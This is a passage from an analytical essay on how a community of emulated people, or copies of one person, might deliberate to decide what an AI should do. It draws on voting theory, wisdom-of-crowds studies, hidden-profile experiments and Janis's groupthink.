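| The 1,000 copies | Copies of one person | A large supermajority for a plan the AI can carry out |

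A supermajority rule can avoid the inconsistency that List and Pettit found in majority voting. Suppose that each of the three incompatible judgments in their court case (valid contract, breach, no liability) needed the support of more than two-thirds of the members to pass. If all three passed, fewer than a third of the members would have rejected each one, so at least one member must have accepted all three. No consistent member would do that, so the three judgments can't all pass. More generally, if k judgments can't all be true together, consistent members will never accept them all under a rule that requires a share of votes greater than

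(k − 1) / k

With three judgments, the threshold is two-thirds. With twenty, it is 95 percent, so a community making many connected decisions would need to be nearly unanimous. The disadvantage is that the group may decide nothing. Under the two-thirds rule, the three judges wouldn't reach a judgment on the contract, the breach or the liability. A court has to decide the case, but emulations with unlimited time could keep talking. The example of 1,000 copies doesn't specify what the AI should do if they never agree.

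The number of members is just as hard to settle. Carlsmith considers ten copies thinking for a thousand years, with another ten checking every step, then asks why not a hundred copies, a billion years, or more layers of checking. He also complains that people who propose such groups rarely explain what rules and institutions the groups would have. Without those details, it's difficult to judge whether a proposed community would correct its members' mistakes or spread them.

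### Choosing the members

Choosing who joins a community is already a choice of values. A designer who admitted only utilitarians, or only priests, could guess much of the result before the deliberation began. Even admitting only sensible people would require the designer to decide what counts as sensible.

Yudkowsky responded to this problem by including everybody. He thought that the programmers had no right to a larger vote than anyone else, and that excluding anyone would give people a reason to fight over the AI. To test the idea, he imagined al-Qaeda programmers building such an AI who were cautious enough to worry about their own moral mistakes. He would want them to consult all of humanity, not only people who shared their faith, so he concluded that he should do the same.

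Even "everybody" needs a definition. Yudkowsky would start with the humans alive today and let them decide whether to include chimpanzees. But infants and people with advanced dementia may lack the wishes that the rest of humanity would want to protect on their behalf. The choice of generation matters too. Most Europeans today would probably hate a future based on the values of Europeans in 1300, and people in 2700 may feel the same way about a future based on ours.

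A designer might instead choose members for their character. *The IABIED statement is not literally true*, a forum post, disputes the claim that anyone who builds superhuman AI will kill everyone. Its author imagines emulating some friends and running billions of instances of them at a hundred times normal speed. The author has friends capable enough to make this group extremely powerful, and expects some of them are benevolent enough that the group probably wouldn't kill all humans. Not killing all humans is a much lower standard than deciding well what the future should contain, and the approach relies on the author's own judgment of who is benevolent.

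One of Yudkowsky's alternatives, if his first plan failed, was similar: an imaginary civilization of genetically varied people, all from the nicest one percent of humanity. He would allow the programmers about three attempts, because trying many groups until they found one they liked would be rigging the result. Choosing among three options gives the programmers log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future.

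The designer has to choose whose values to include whether emulating one person or a community, but a lone deliberator's values would count for everything. Even an exceptionally good person would be a risky choice. Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor whom Mill considered the best and most enlightened man of his time, persecuted the Christians. If the designer misjudged one member of a diverse community, the mistake would matter less, provided the others had enough power to resist that member.

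### Who gains power along the way

Members who start with equal power may not keep it. Christiano noted that the early steps of idealizing a group can change the balance of power within it, and with emulations this could happen very quickly. If a community of 100 people, each with one vote, let its members copy themselves and gave every copy a vote, someone who made 99 copies would hold 100 of the 199 votes. The community might have allowed copying for a harmless reason, such as getting through more reading, without realizing that one member could then decide every later vote.

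Giving each founding member a fixed vote, however many copies they made, would prevent this takeover, but a majority could still take over by voting. Yudkowsky worried that once the AI had extrapolated people's wishes, only 20 percent might care about being kind. The other 80 percent could then vote to exclude that minority, or to make sure that its members grew up selfish too. He called this a real possibility but refused to write in a list of rights to prevent it. If he drew up ten rights, he expected to get at least three wrong, and he thought that dictating the outcome would amount to taking over the world. The most he would consider was a "Last Judge", someone who looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve it or stop the process.

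Christiano suggested moving in small steps, with the people at each stage approving the next. This works best at the start, when the improvements are fairly obvious, such as removing the danger of extinction so that people have time to think, and is less useful when the remaining choices are hard. Approval is also weak evidence that a step is good after power has shifted, because the members who gained from one step are the ones who approve the next. Carlsmith similarly argues that an individual who has been brainwashed may sincerely endorse the brainwashing afterwards.

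One reason to start with a group is that it leaves more options open. Yudkowsky argued that people who decide together can later choose to let each person go their own way, but people who each follow their own wishes have no way to revise the rules between them. He was comparing two ways of satisfying people's wishes, and his argument applies only partly to emulations. A lone deliberator who can make copies can always create company, but the copies will have the same memories and values. To bring in someone different, the deliberator would need the designer to provide models of other people's brains.

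### When the social pressure turns bad

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, listed ways that indirect normativity could fail. One was "social pressures going bad", and another was that people might become twisted in their ideal surroundings in ways nobody can yet predict. He argued that because people outside those surroundings can already describe these failures, they can't define human values as whatever the people inside conclude.

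Someone replied that the people inside could think about these dangers too. They could develop a theory of what goes wrong, then seal off part of their community and watch how it behaved. Armstrong called this a way to dismiss almost any objection, because any problem could be left to wiser versions of ourselves. He had thought of some of the problems himself and didn't assume that anyone else would, or that they would do so before altering their own minds, so he thought the scheme would need a huge number of different people. But more people would also increase the risk of harmful social dynamics, unless someone designed the community carefully in advance. Another participant thought it might be enough to explain the most important dangers to the emulations at the start and let them work out the rest.

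Mill's examples suggest one danger to put on that list. He believed that the Athenian court that condemned Socrates honestly thought him guilty, so a group can, without any bad intentions, silence the person it most needs to hear. An emulated majority that controlled the computer could do this more gently, by pausing a troublesome member for a century while the debate went on. A designer who wants the benefits Mill described would have to make sure that no majority, however large, could pause, edit or delete a dissenter.

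## When many independent judgments beat one

At a livestock show in Plymouth in 1906, competitors paid sixpence each to guess how much a fat ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. Some were experienced butchers and farmers, while others probably relied on hearsay. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed their cards and reported the results in *Vox Populi* (1907). The middle guess of the 787 he could use was 1,207 pounds, and the dressed ox weighed 1,198. Most competitors did much worse on their own, since half guessed below 1,162 pounds or above 1,236.

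Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked Galton's papers and found small copying errors. The middle guess was really 1,208 pounds. The ox weighed 1,197 pounds, which was also the mean of all the guesses.

Hitting the exact weight took some luck, but a simple identity shows how much averaging helps. For any set of guesses,

squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − variance of the guesses

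The variance is the average squared distance of the guesses from their own mean. It can't be negative, so by this measure the average is at least as accurate as the typical member. In Plymouth the guesses had a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of about 62 pounds, and since the mean was correct, averaging removed all of the individual error. But the identity also holds when the whole crowd is wrong. If everyone had guessed 2,000 pounds, the variance would have been zero and the average would have been as wrong as each guess.

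Galton thought the average competitor was probably about as fit to judge the ox's weight as the average voter is to judge most political issues. He also noted that passion and oratory had not affected the guesses, but a community of emulations discussing what is good would have a lot of both.

### Majority votes

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved a similar result about voting in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* entry describes it as the first and simplest of a family of theorems relating a group's accuracy to its size. A group votes between two answers, one of which is correct. Each member has the same probability p of choosing correctly, and their votes are independent, so one member's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. With an odd number of members n, the probability that the majority is right is

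P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here k is the number of members who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k members out of n. With 11 judges, the sum runs from k = 6 to k = 11.

| Number of judges | Majority is right if each judge is right 60% of the time | Majority is right if each judge is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
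| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

A larger group is therefore better only if its members are right more than half the time. If they are usually wrong, adding members makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

As the group grows, the figures in the middle column approach 100 percent, which would make a huge group infallible. Dietrich and Spiekermann doubt this conclusion in *Jury Theorems* (2016) because they see a fundamental tension between the assumptions that voters are competent and that they are independent.

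An example shows how the two can conflict. Suppose 80 percent of the questions a community faces are straightforward, and each member gets 70 percent of those right. The other 20 percent are misleading, and each member gets only 20 percent of those right. Each member is then right 60 percent of the time overall, like the better judges in the table. But the majority vote of a very large community will get almost every straightforward question right and almost every misleading one wrong, so its accuracy levels off at 80 percent. The votes aren't independent across all the questions, since one member's mistake suggests that the question is misleading and that the others are probably wrong too. They may be independent within each kind of question, but then the members aren't competent on the misleading ones.

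Some moral questions have probably been misleading in this way. In a society that takes slavery for granted, polling more citizens on its morality would only make the wrong verdict more certain. A designer can test how often emulated people are right about arithmetic or history, but has no known answers to check them against in ethics, and so can't tell which column of the table applies.

### Errors that people share

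Independence is a matter of degree. Correlation measures how strongly judges' errors go together, from 0 when they are unrelated to 1 when they are identical. Suppose each of n judges gives answers with standard deviation s, and every pair of judges has correlation r. The variance of their average then combines n individual variances of s² with n(n − 1) shared terms of rs², all divided by n². Taking the square root gives

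standard deviation of the average = s × √(r + (1 − r)/n)

With s = 10 and 100 judges, the results are:

| Correlation between judges | Standard deviation of the average | Independent judges who would do as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 7.1 | about 2 |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | about 1.1 |

Adding judges shrinks only the second term under the root, so the standard deviation never falls below s√r. At a correlation of 0.5, a million judges reduce the standard deviation no more than two independent judges would.

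Copies of one person would probably make highly correlated judgments, and keeping them apart wouldn't remove the errors they started with. In the Dutch casino contests, the variance of players' personal biases was about twice that of their random noise, so two guesses by the same player had a correlation of about two-thirds. If copies' answers were that correlated, the average of 1,000 copies would have a standard deviation of 8.2, compared with 0.3 for 1,000 independent strangers.

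Choosing different people for their similar views creates some of the same problem. Suppose a designer has one judge whose errors have a standard deviation of 10 and adds an equally accurate judge from the same school of thought. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the average of their judgments has a standard deviation of about 9.7. Adding an outsider with a standard deviation of 14 and unrelated errors instead would reduce it to 8.6, even though the outsider is less accurate. A designer who admits only the people whose judgment seems best may therefore get a less accurate group, especially if agreeing with the designer makes someone's judgment seem better.

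So far this covers only the scatter of the answers around their own centre. Adding a shared bias b, like the one in the casino contests, gives

expected squared error of the average = b² + s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

As in those contests, adding judges doesn't change b, which can be large. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 students in Zurich for the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy. The median first guess was 300 kilometres, but the border is 734 kilometres long. The students hadn't yet seen one another's answers, so they made this error independently, and asking thousands more students like them would probably have produced much the same figure.

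### Seeing other people's answers

The border was one of six questions in an experiment on social influence. The students sat in separate cubicles in groups of 12 and never spoke to one another. They estimated each answer five times and earned money for accuracy. On two questions they saw nobody else's estimates, on two they saw the group's average after each round, and on the other two they saw every member's estimate.

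When students saw other people's estimates, their own became much more similar, but the error of the group's average barely changed. The correct answer ended up closer to the edge of the group's range of estimates, so an outsider who relied on that range would have been more easily misled. The students also became more confident. Lorenz and colleagues concluded that even this mild form of influence undermines the wisdom of crowds.

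Individual students' answers did improve, however, because they moved towards the average, although the average itself hardly improved. By the identity that explains Galton's result, if the variance falls and the group's error stays the same, the members' average error must fall too. Becker (2018) makes this point in a doctoral dissertation, *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, and cites a 2011 reanalysis by Farrell that confirmed it in the Zurich data.

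This is a warning for any scheme that treats agreement as a signal to act, such as the supermajority rule for 1,000 copies of Christiano. If the copies had seen one another's opinions, the supermajority might mainly reflect their influence on each other. A vote taken before they conferred would be better evidence, though their shared blind spots would still limit it.

A later experiment found that influence could improve the average, depending on who had it. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, recruited people online to estimate such things as the calories in a meal or the number of sweets in a jar. Each person answered alone, then saw the average answer of the people they were connected to and revised their own answer twice. There were 40 people in a group, and the groups came in three kinds:

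- In 13 groups, everyone was connected to four others, so all had equal influence.
- In another 13, one person was connected to everybody and the rest saw only that person's answers.
- In eight control groups, people revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

The researchers measured errors in units of the standard deviation of people's first answers:

| Group | Error of the average before | Error of the average after |
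|---|---|---|
| Equal influence | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Central person's answer pulled the group towards the truth | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Central person's answer pulled the group away from the truth | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| No contact | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The average improved in 12 of the 13 groups whose members had equal influence. Nobody knew who was accurate, but people with better first answers tended to revise them less than others whose answers were just as far from their neighbours'. The group's average therefore moved towards the answers of its more accurate members. This could help a community of emulations, but only if its stubborn members tend to be right. In ethics, stubbornness might depend more on temperament, or on how long someone has defended a view in public, than on being right.

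Putting one person at the centre produced larger changes in both directions. A designer may find it hard to choose someone reliable for this position, because people's accuracy on one kind of question in this experiment barely predicted their accuracy on another, with average correlations of only 0.03 to 0.04. People who have thought about ethics for a century might differ more consistently in skill, but the designer would still need some way to identify the best of them.

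These groups revised their answers only twice. To predict what happens over more rounds, Becker and colleagues used a model in which each person repeatedly mixes their own answer with their neighbours':

new answer = a × own answer + (1 − a) × average of neighbours' answers

The number a is the weight a person gives to their own view. If nobody learns anything new, connected people who follow this rule eventually all agree. In a group of 40 with equal connections and equal values of a, each person's first answer contributes one-fortieth of the final answer. With one person at the centre, that person's first answer contributes half, and the other 39 share the rest. A community that only exchanged verdicts for a century could therefore reach complete agreement with no more information than its first answers contained.

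### Why the experiments differ

The two experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The Zurich students all saw the same information, so their groups were more like the later experiment's groups with equal influence than its groups with a central person. Their group error also fell slightly, though not by enough to rule out chance. The improvement from equal influence in the later experiment was only about 11 percent, which would be hard to detect in groups of 12. How the information was presented probably doesn't explain the difference either. *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* (Jayles, Sire and Kurvers, 2021) found comparable gains in accuracy whether people saw all the estimates or only the average.

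The kind of question seems to matter more. When the Zurich students were asked for Switzerland's population density, their first guesses averaged 2,644 people per square kilometre. The true figure was 184, and most guesses were much closer to it than the mean was, but a few very high ones raised the mean. In cases like this, giving one randomly chosen person extra influence tends to help, because that person's guess is probably not one of the extreme ones.

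Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. Groups did better with unequal influence when the first guesses included a long tail of extreme values, and with equal influence when the guesses clustered more evenly. Most of the questions produced guesses with long tails. This complicates the view in Centola's *Network Science of Collective Intelligence* (2022) that the concentration of influence is the key network property behind the wisdom of crowds. A designer still doesn't have to appoint a leader, because taking the median limits the effect of extreme guesses without giving anyone extra power.

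More recent laboratory work suggests that people also make poor use of what they see. In *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks* (Agranov, Gillen and Persitz, 2025), participants each received a private clue about the correct answer and could watch their neighbours' guesses. They reacted too little to new information, even when everyone could see everyone else's guesses. Emulations might learn to do better with practice, at least on questions whose answers they could check.

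All of these experiments used questions with definite answers and gave people minutes to respond. They show how errors combine when people make quick estimates, but reveal little about whether the same people's errors would still be correlated after they had studied a question for a hundred years.

### Diversity and ability

Averaging helps with estimates but often not with solutions. Becker points out that two poor estimates can average to an accurate one, but combining two poor solutions won't necessarily produce a good one. Much of a long deliberation would be spent looking for solutions, such as an argument that avoids an objection or a constitution that people could live under.

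Lu Hong and Scott Page (2004), in *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers*, argued that a varied team can solve problems better than a team of the best individuals. They simulated simple problem solvers searching a ring of positions for the highest value. Each solver had a short list of step sizes, such as 3, 7 and 10. It looked ahead by each step size in turn, moved if it found a higher value, and stopped when none of its steps helped. Another member of the team then continued from there, and the team stopped when no member could find a higher value. Teams chosen at random usually reached higher values than teams of the best solvers, because the best solvers had similar lists and got stuck in the same places.

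They also proved that a large enough random team will outperform an equally large team of the top performers from a much bigger random draw. The theorem assumes that no solver always finds the best answer, but that whenever one is stuck short of it, some other solver in the pool can make progress.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that this result is much less impressive than it sounds. Because the draws allow repeats, a large enough draw contains many copies of the top solver, and the team of "top performers" consists entirely of those copies. They all get stuck wherever the original does, so a team that includes whatever other solvers are needed will beat them. She also argued that the theorem was false as first stated, because it lacked a necessary assumption, and that the simulation showed a benefit of randomness in search and had no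 bearing on diversity among people.

Her objections are strong against using the theorem to decide whom a university or company should hire. No employer chooses between a varied team and 20 copies of its best applicant. The designer of an emulated community might face that choice, which would make the trivial part of the theorem useful. Suppose that Ann can solve eight of ten problems, Bea only the first five, and Carl only the last five. Two Anns solve eight problems between them, while Bea and Carl solve all ten. Copies of Ann could narrow this gap if they studied different subjects for long enough, and so might one Ann with enough time.

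Everyone in Hong and Page's model also agrees on which of two positions is higher. When Bea finds a better answer, Carl can see that it is better and continue from there. A group looking for a proof has something close to this agreement. If a group's members care about different things, a change that one member considers an improvement may seem worse to another, and they can't agree on when to pass the problem along.

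### What an average of values would mean

Condorcet's theorem concerns choices with exactly one objectively correct option (Dietrich 2008). In *Voting in Search of the Public Good*, Hawthorne applies similar results to democracy by assuming that there is a public good for voters to discover. He shows that a majority can be very good at identifying it even if individual voters are only moderately competent. A moral realist can likewise assume that there are moral truths to discover and treat each emulation's verdict as evidence about them. More verdicts would then help if people's moral judgment is better than chance and their errors aren't too strongly correlated.

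If there is no such truth, averaging different people's values divides influence among them rather than estimating anything, and the choice of average is a political decision. Suppose five emulations are deciding what share of the world's resources should go to protecting animals, and they favour 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent. Both the mean and the median are 30. If the one who favours 50 claims to want 100, the mean rises to 40 but the median stays at 30. Galton preferred the median because a majority would reject any other figure as too high or too low.

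In the ox contest, nobody could gain by exaggerating, since only an accurate guess won a prize. But a few of the Zurich students gave up their chance of payment by entering absurdly large numbers, apparently for the fun of moving the average. An emulation that cared deeply about animals would have a much better reason to exaggerate. Lorenz and colleagues also expected people to follow one another more on matters of opinion than on factual questions, so a community might settle on a figure before anyone had thought hard about it.

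The scale on which answers are averaged can matter as much as the rule for combining them. Suppose three emulations are asked how many chickens' lives are worth as much as one human life, and they answer 1, 100 and 10,000. The ordinary mean is 3,367. The geometric mean, which averages the answers by their order of magnitude, is 100. When people guessed the population density of Switzerland, the geometric mean of their guesses was 132, much closer to the true figure of 184 than the ordinary mean of 2,644. The emulations have no true figure to compare with, so they would have to choose a method on other grounds, and they would know whose answers each method favoured.

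An average has a clearer meaning when all the answers come from copies of one person. If the goal is to learn what that person would conclude after reflection, each copy's answer is a sample, and averaging reduces the effect of accidents such as the order in which the copies read books. But this works only if the answers cluster around one view. If half the copies decided that the AI should fill the universe with people and the other half decided that it should leave the universe empty, filling half of it might satisfy none of them.

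## When discussion finds the right answer and when it stops too early

In the averaging experiments, people saw at most one another's answers, never the reasons for them. When people can give reasons, one person who is right can convince several who are wrong. On some puzzles, this lets small groups do far better than people working alone.

### A puzzle that groups solve

The best-known example is the selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the sides facing up show E, K, 4 and 7. The solver has to say which cards they need to turn over to check the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other." Most people choose E alone, or E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because an odd number behind the E would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Nothing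 behind the 4 could break it, since consonants can have even numbers too.

In 1998 the psychologists David Moshman and Molly Geil gave this task to 143 undergraduates. Only 9 percent of those who worked alone chose the right cards, compared with 75 percent of the 20 groups of five or six who discussed it. Perhaps the successful groups simply contained someone who already knew the answer. But if each person has a 9 percent chance of solving the task, the chance that a group of n people includes at least one solver is

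1 − 0.91ⁿ

This is 38 percent for five people and 43 percent for six. About a third of the groups therefore seem to have found the answer by talking, though 20 groups are too few for a precise figure. Moshman and Geil credited shared reasoning rather than imitation or pressure. Later experiments found smaller but still large differences between individuals and groups. Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007) reported 9 percent for individuals and 50 percent for groups, and Mercier and colleagues (2016) 20 and 63 percent.

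These results fit the argumentative theory of reasoning, which holds that people check others' arguments more strictly than their own and so should reason better together. They are weaker evidence against a lone deliberator than they seem from the percentages, because the students had only a short session, while an emulated person could study logic for a decade. But extra time helps only if the person uses it, and someone who feels sure that the answer is E and 4 has no reason to keep thinking.

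### Groups and their best members

Doing better than its average member is an easy test for a group. The psychologist Patrick Laughlin used a harder test, comparing groups with the best of an equal number of people working alone. In one series of experiments, participants had to work out which digit from 0 to 9 each of the letters A to J stood for. On each turn they proposed a sum in letters, such as A + B, and received the answer in letters, such as DG. They then guessed at the code and learned whether they were right. Here D has to be 1, because two different digits can't add up to more than 17. A cleverer move is to add all ten letters at once. The total is always 45, so the two letters in the answer stand for 4 and 5.

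Laughlin and three colleagues reported in 2006 that groups of three, four and five needed fewer turns than the best of an equal number of individuals working alone, while pairs only matched the better of two individuals. According to the British Psychological Society, the groups also used more sophisticated equations, but groups of four or five did no better than groups of three. If that holds for other problems of this kind, a designer would gain little from using more than three members.

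Laughlin thought groups do well on such problems because the answers are demonstrable. A demonstrable question is one whose right answer, once someone states it, can be shown to others to be right. In 1986 he and Alan Ellis listed four conditions for this:

- The members share a system for judging answers, such as arithmetic.
- They have enough information to find the answer.
- Members who are wrong can recognize the right answer when they hear it.
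- A member who is right has the ability, motivation and time to explain it to them.

On mathematical problems, one correct member is often enough to persuade the whole group. On general-knowledge questions, a correct member usually needs the support of a second, because the others can't check the answer. On matters of judgment, nobody can prove an answer right, and the group usually adopts the majority's view. Laughlin treated the difference between these kinds of problem as one of degree.

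### Where moral questions fall

Many moral disputes fail Laughlin's first condition because the people involved have no shared system for judging answers. One emulation might think that only total happiness matters, and another that some acts are wrong however much happiness they produce. Neither can then prove a conclusion to the other the way a student can prove that D is 1. Unlimited time satisfies part of the fourth condition and may help with the second, but it doesn't by itself give people a shared system.

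A moral argument can still have demonstrable parts. Suppose a member believes that pain matters only in creatures that can reason, but also that it matters in newborn babies. Another member can point out that newborns can't reason, and the first will probably see the problem at once. The first member then has to give up one of the two beliefs, but the contradiction doesn't show which one. Most people would keep the belief about babies, but someone attached to the theory could keep the theory instead. Discussion may therefore be good at finding contradictions in people's moral views but much less good at finding the right view. A lone thinker can look for contradictions too, but may miss the ones that don't feel like contradictions.

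A community could also misjudge which kind of question it faces. If its members share a moral theory, conclusions that follow from the theory will seem to them as demonstrable as arithmetic. Outsiders who reject the theory would see that the members agree, but would not consider the conclusions proven.

### Forecasting in teams

Forecasts about world events are hard to prove when people make them, but they can later be checked against what happened. From 2011 to 2013, an American intelligence research agency sponsored a forecasting tournament with questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment that one of the competing research groups ran during the tournament. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned volunteers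 to work alone, to work alone but see how everyone's forecasts were distributed, or to join teams of up to 25 who shared news and criticized one another's reasoning on a website.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score. For each possible outcome, they took the difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 if it occurred, 0 if it didn't), squared it, and added the results. A person who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores

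(0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02

if it happens, and 1.62 if it doesn't. Zero is perfect, and someone who always says 50 percent on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. These are the first year's average scores for forecasters who had no training in probability, on questions that stayed open for at least a month:

| Arrangement | Forecasts in a question's first week | Forecasts in its last week |
|---|---|---|
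| Alone | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| In a team | 0.42 | 0.22 |

Everyone started at about the same level, but team members improved more over the following weeks. In the second year, untrained team members were ahead from the first week and finished at 0.16, compared with 0.26 for people working alone. Members who posted more comments tended to be more accurate.

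But the researchers also gave teams an advantage by teaching them to keep high standards of evidence and offer constructive criticism. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from this teaching rather than from working together. A designer could teach a community the same things, though some of them might help a lone thinker too.

The scores are averages of individual accuracy, so they can be used to compare a lone deliberator with one member of a community, and on this evidence the member does better. They don't show whether a team's combined forecast would beat the average forecast of the same number of people working alone, since averaging would cancel some of the solitary forecasters' errors.

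In the second year, the researchers put 60 of the best forecasters into five teams of 12. These "superforecasters" had an average score of 0.07 in the last week. They also updated more often, making 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. Because no equally skilled forecasters worked alone that year, the experiment can't separate the effect of working with other skilled forecasters from the effects of talent and effort.

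Teams could also be more wrong than individuals. For one question, forecasters estimated the probability of a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters gave this a low and falling probability. In December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone.

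The forecasters could see from their scores how well they were doing. An emulated community could get similar feedback by forecasting past events it hadn't read about, but it couldn't get such feedback on its moral conclusions.

### Facts that only one member knows

Groups have the most to gain from discussion when each member knows something different. For example, four emulations might have to choose between plans A and B for the AI. Each knows one merit of A that the others don't, and all four know the same two merits of B. If every merit counts equally, each member has two reasons to choose B and only one to choose A, so each prefers B. But together they know four merits of A and only two of B. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because no member can identify the best option from their own information alone.

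The group can find the better plan by pooling what its members know, but Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, argued that ordinary discussion often fails to do this. All four members have a chance to bring up a merit of B, whereas each merit of A depends on one person. If everyone independently mentions each fact they know with probability p, the chances that a fact comes up are

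known to one member: p

known to all four: 1 − (1 − p)⁴

With p = 0.3, each merit of A has a 30 percent chance of coming up and each merit of B a 76 percent chance. The average discussion then includes 1.2 merits of A and 1.5 of B, which makes B look better. With p = 0.9 it includes 3.6 merits of A and 2 of B, so a more thorough discussion would favour the right plan. But Stasser and Titus also expected people to mention facts that support the option they already prefer, and here everyone prefers B.

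They tested their model on students at Miami University, who met in groups of four to choose a student president from three fictional candidates. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, B and C each had four of both, and the remaining points were neutral. In some groups, everyone read the full profiles. In others, each member read only two of A's good points but all four of his bad ones, and all four of B's good points but only one of his bad ones. Together, the members still had all the information.

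These groups could have worked out that A was the best candidate, but they tended to choose whichever candidate had the most support before the discussion. Stasser and Titus asked members what they remembered about the candidates and found that discussion had tended to preserve the distorted views people started with.

Many later experiments showed the same pattern. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies from over 25 years and found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had full information. Groups did better when they mentioned more of the facts that only one member knew. Talking by computer instead of face to face made no clear difference, which is somewhat relevant to emulations, who might communicate either way.

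Repeating facts that the whole group knows doesn't make up for leaving others out. In *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three tried to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. They spent more of the discussion on facts they all knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

The order in which facts come up also matters. In *Diagnosing groups*, Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1998) asked teams of three physicians to diagnose two hypothetical patients. The physicians brought up shared information sooner than information only one had. A team that stops as soon as it agrees is therefore most likely to miss the facts that could have changed its mind.

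People may search more thoroughly if they believe there is an answer to find. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* tested this with a murder mystery, telling some groups of students that they had enough evidence to identify the murderer and others that they didn't. When each important clue was known to only one member, the groups told they had enough evidence were more likely to name the right suspect.

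If the result in *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* carries over, a community that believes in moral truth might examine its members' knowledge more carefully than one that thinks it is only comparing tastes. A designer could encourage the belief in moral truth, but that would mean taking a side on one of the questions the community is supposed to answer.

### When everyone has heard everything

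Even a group that shares every fact may keep its first opinion. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) gave people part of the information about a decision, let them form a preference, and then had them read a transcript of an invented discussion that contained all the information. Few of those whose initial information was misleading found the best option. Participants rated facts that supported their first choice as better than facts that didn't.

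This needn't come from stubbornness. People test a claim harder when it conflicts with what they believe, so they find more of its weaknesses than they would in a claim that fits.

The transcript still left some room for social influence, because the invented members confirmed one another's facts. *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles* (Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues, 2010) removed this possibility. In its first experiment, 90 students compared three applicants for a professorship. Some began with information that favoured applicant C, then read a discussion in which the other two members' information favoured B. The full set of facts favoured A. Students who followed the others would therefore choose B, while those who kept their first impression would choose C. A second experiment removed the conversation.

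Faulmüller and colleagues concluded that first preferences mislead people even without social influence. From a comparison with real groups, they estimated that almost half of all groups would fail to solve a hidden profile even if they exchanged every relevant fact and coordinated perfectly.

More time for discussion might not cure this fault, but the fault isn't a reason to prefer a lone deliberator. A lone deliberator who formed a view in the first year would judge the next thousand years' reading by it, with nobody there who had started from a different view. Different starting views seem to help. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues found in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations* that groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the right answer.

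### Janis's theory of groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis thought close groups have a further reason to stop early. He used the word groupthink for their tendency to seek agreement rather than examine alternatives. Members value the group and want its good opinion, so they stop raising doubts, and everyone takes the silence for consent.

His main example was the Bay of Pigs invasion. In April 1961, about 1,400 Cuban exiles trained by the CIA landed in Cuba to overthrow Fidel Castro, whose forces defeated them within three days. President Kennedy's advisers had accepted several assumptions that a little checking would have undermined. One was that the exiles could escape to the Escambray Mountains if the landing failed, although some 80 miles of swamp and jungle lay in between. The historian Arthur Schlesinger, who worked in the White House, opposed the plan in writing but said little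 in the meetings, and later reproached himself for this. The president's brother Robert had taken him aside and told him not to press his objections.

Janis thought close relationships were necessary for groupthink but not sufficient. He thought the risk was greater if the group was cut off from outsiders, had a leader who promoted a favourite plan, lacked an orderly way of considering options, or had members from similar backgrounds. Stress increased the risk further, especially when members had recently failed, faced a moral dilemma, or saw little hope of a better plan than the leader's.

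He listed eight symptoms. Members believe that they can't fail and that their cause is moral. They explain away warnings and hold crude views of their opponents. They keep their doubts quiet, pressure anyone who voices doubts, and assume that everyone agrees. Some appoint themselves "mindguards" and keep unwelcome information from the group, as Robert Kennedy did with Schlesinger's objections.

An emulated community could have many of the features Janis warned about. A sealed simulation cuts its members off from outsiders, and copies of one person have identical backgrounds. Deciding what an AI should do with the future is also about as serious a moral dilemma as anyone could face.

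### How well the theory has held up

By the early 1990s, almost everyone accepted groupthink as real, as the management researchers Aldag and Fuller noted in a critique of the theory. Writers had used it to explain the escalation of the Vietnam War, the Watergate cover-up and the Challenger disaster. One weakness of this evidence is that people chose the cases knowing they had ended badly. Finding that members kept quiet about their doubts in eight out of ten famous failures would mean little if members also did so in eight out of ten successes. Janis did examine two successes, the Marshall Plan and Kennedy's handling of the Cuban missile crisis, but he knew how those had ended too.

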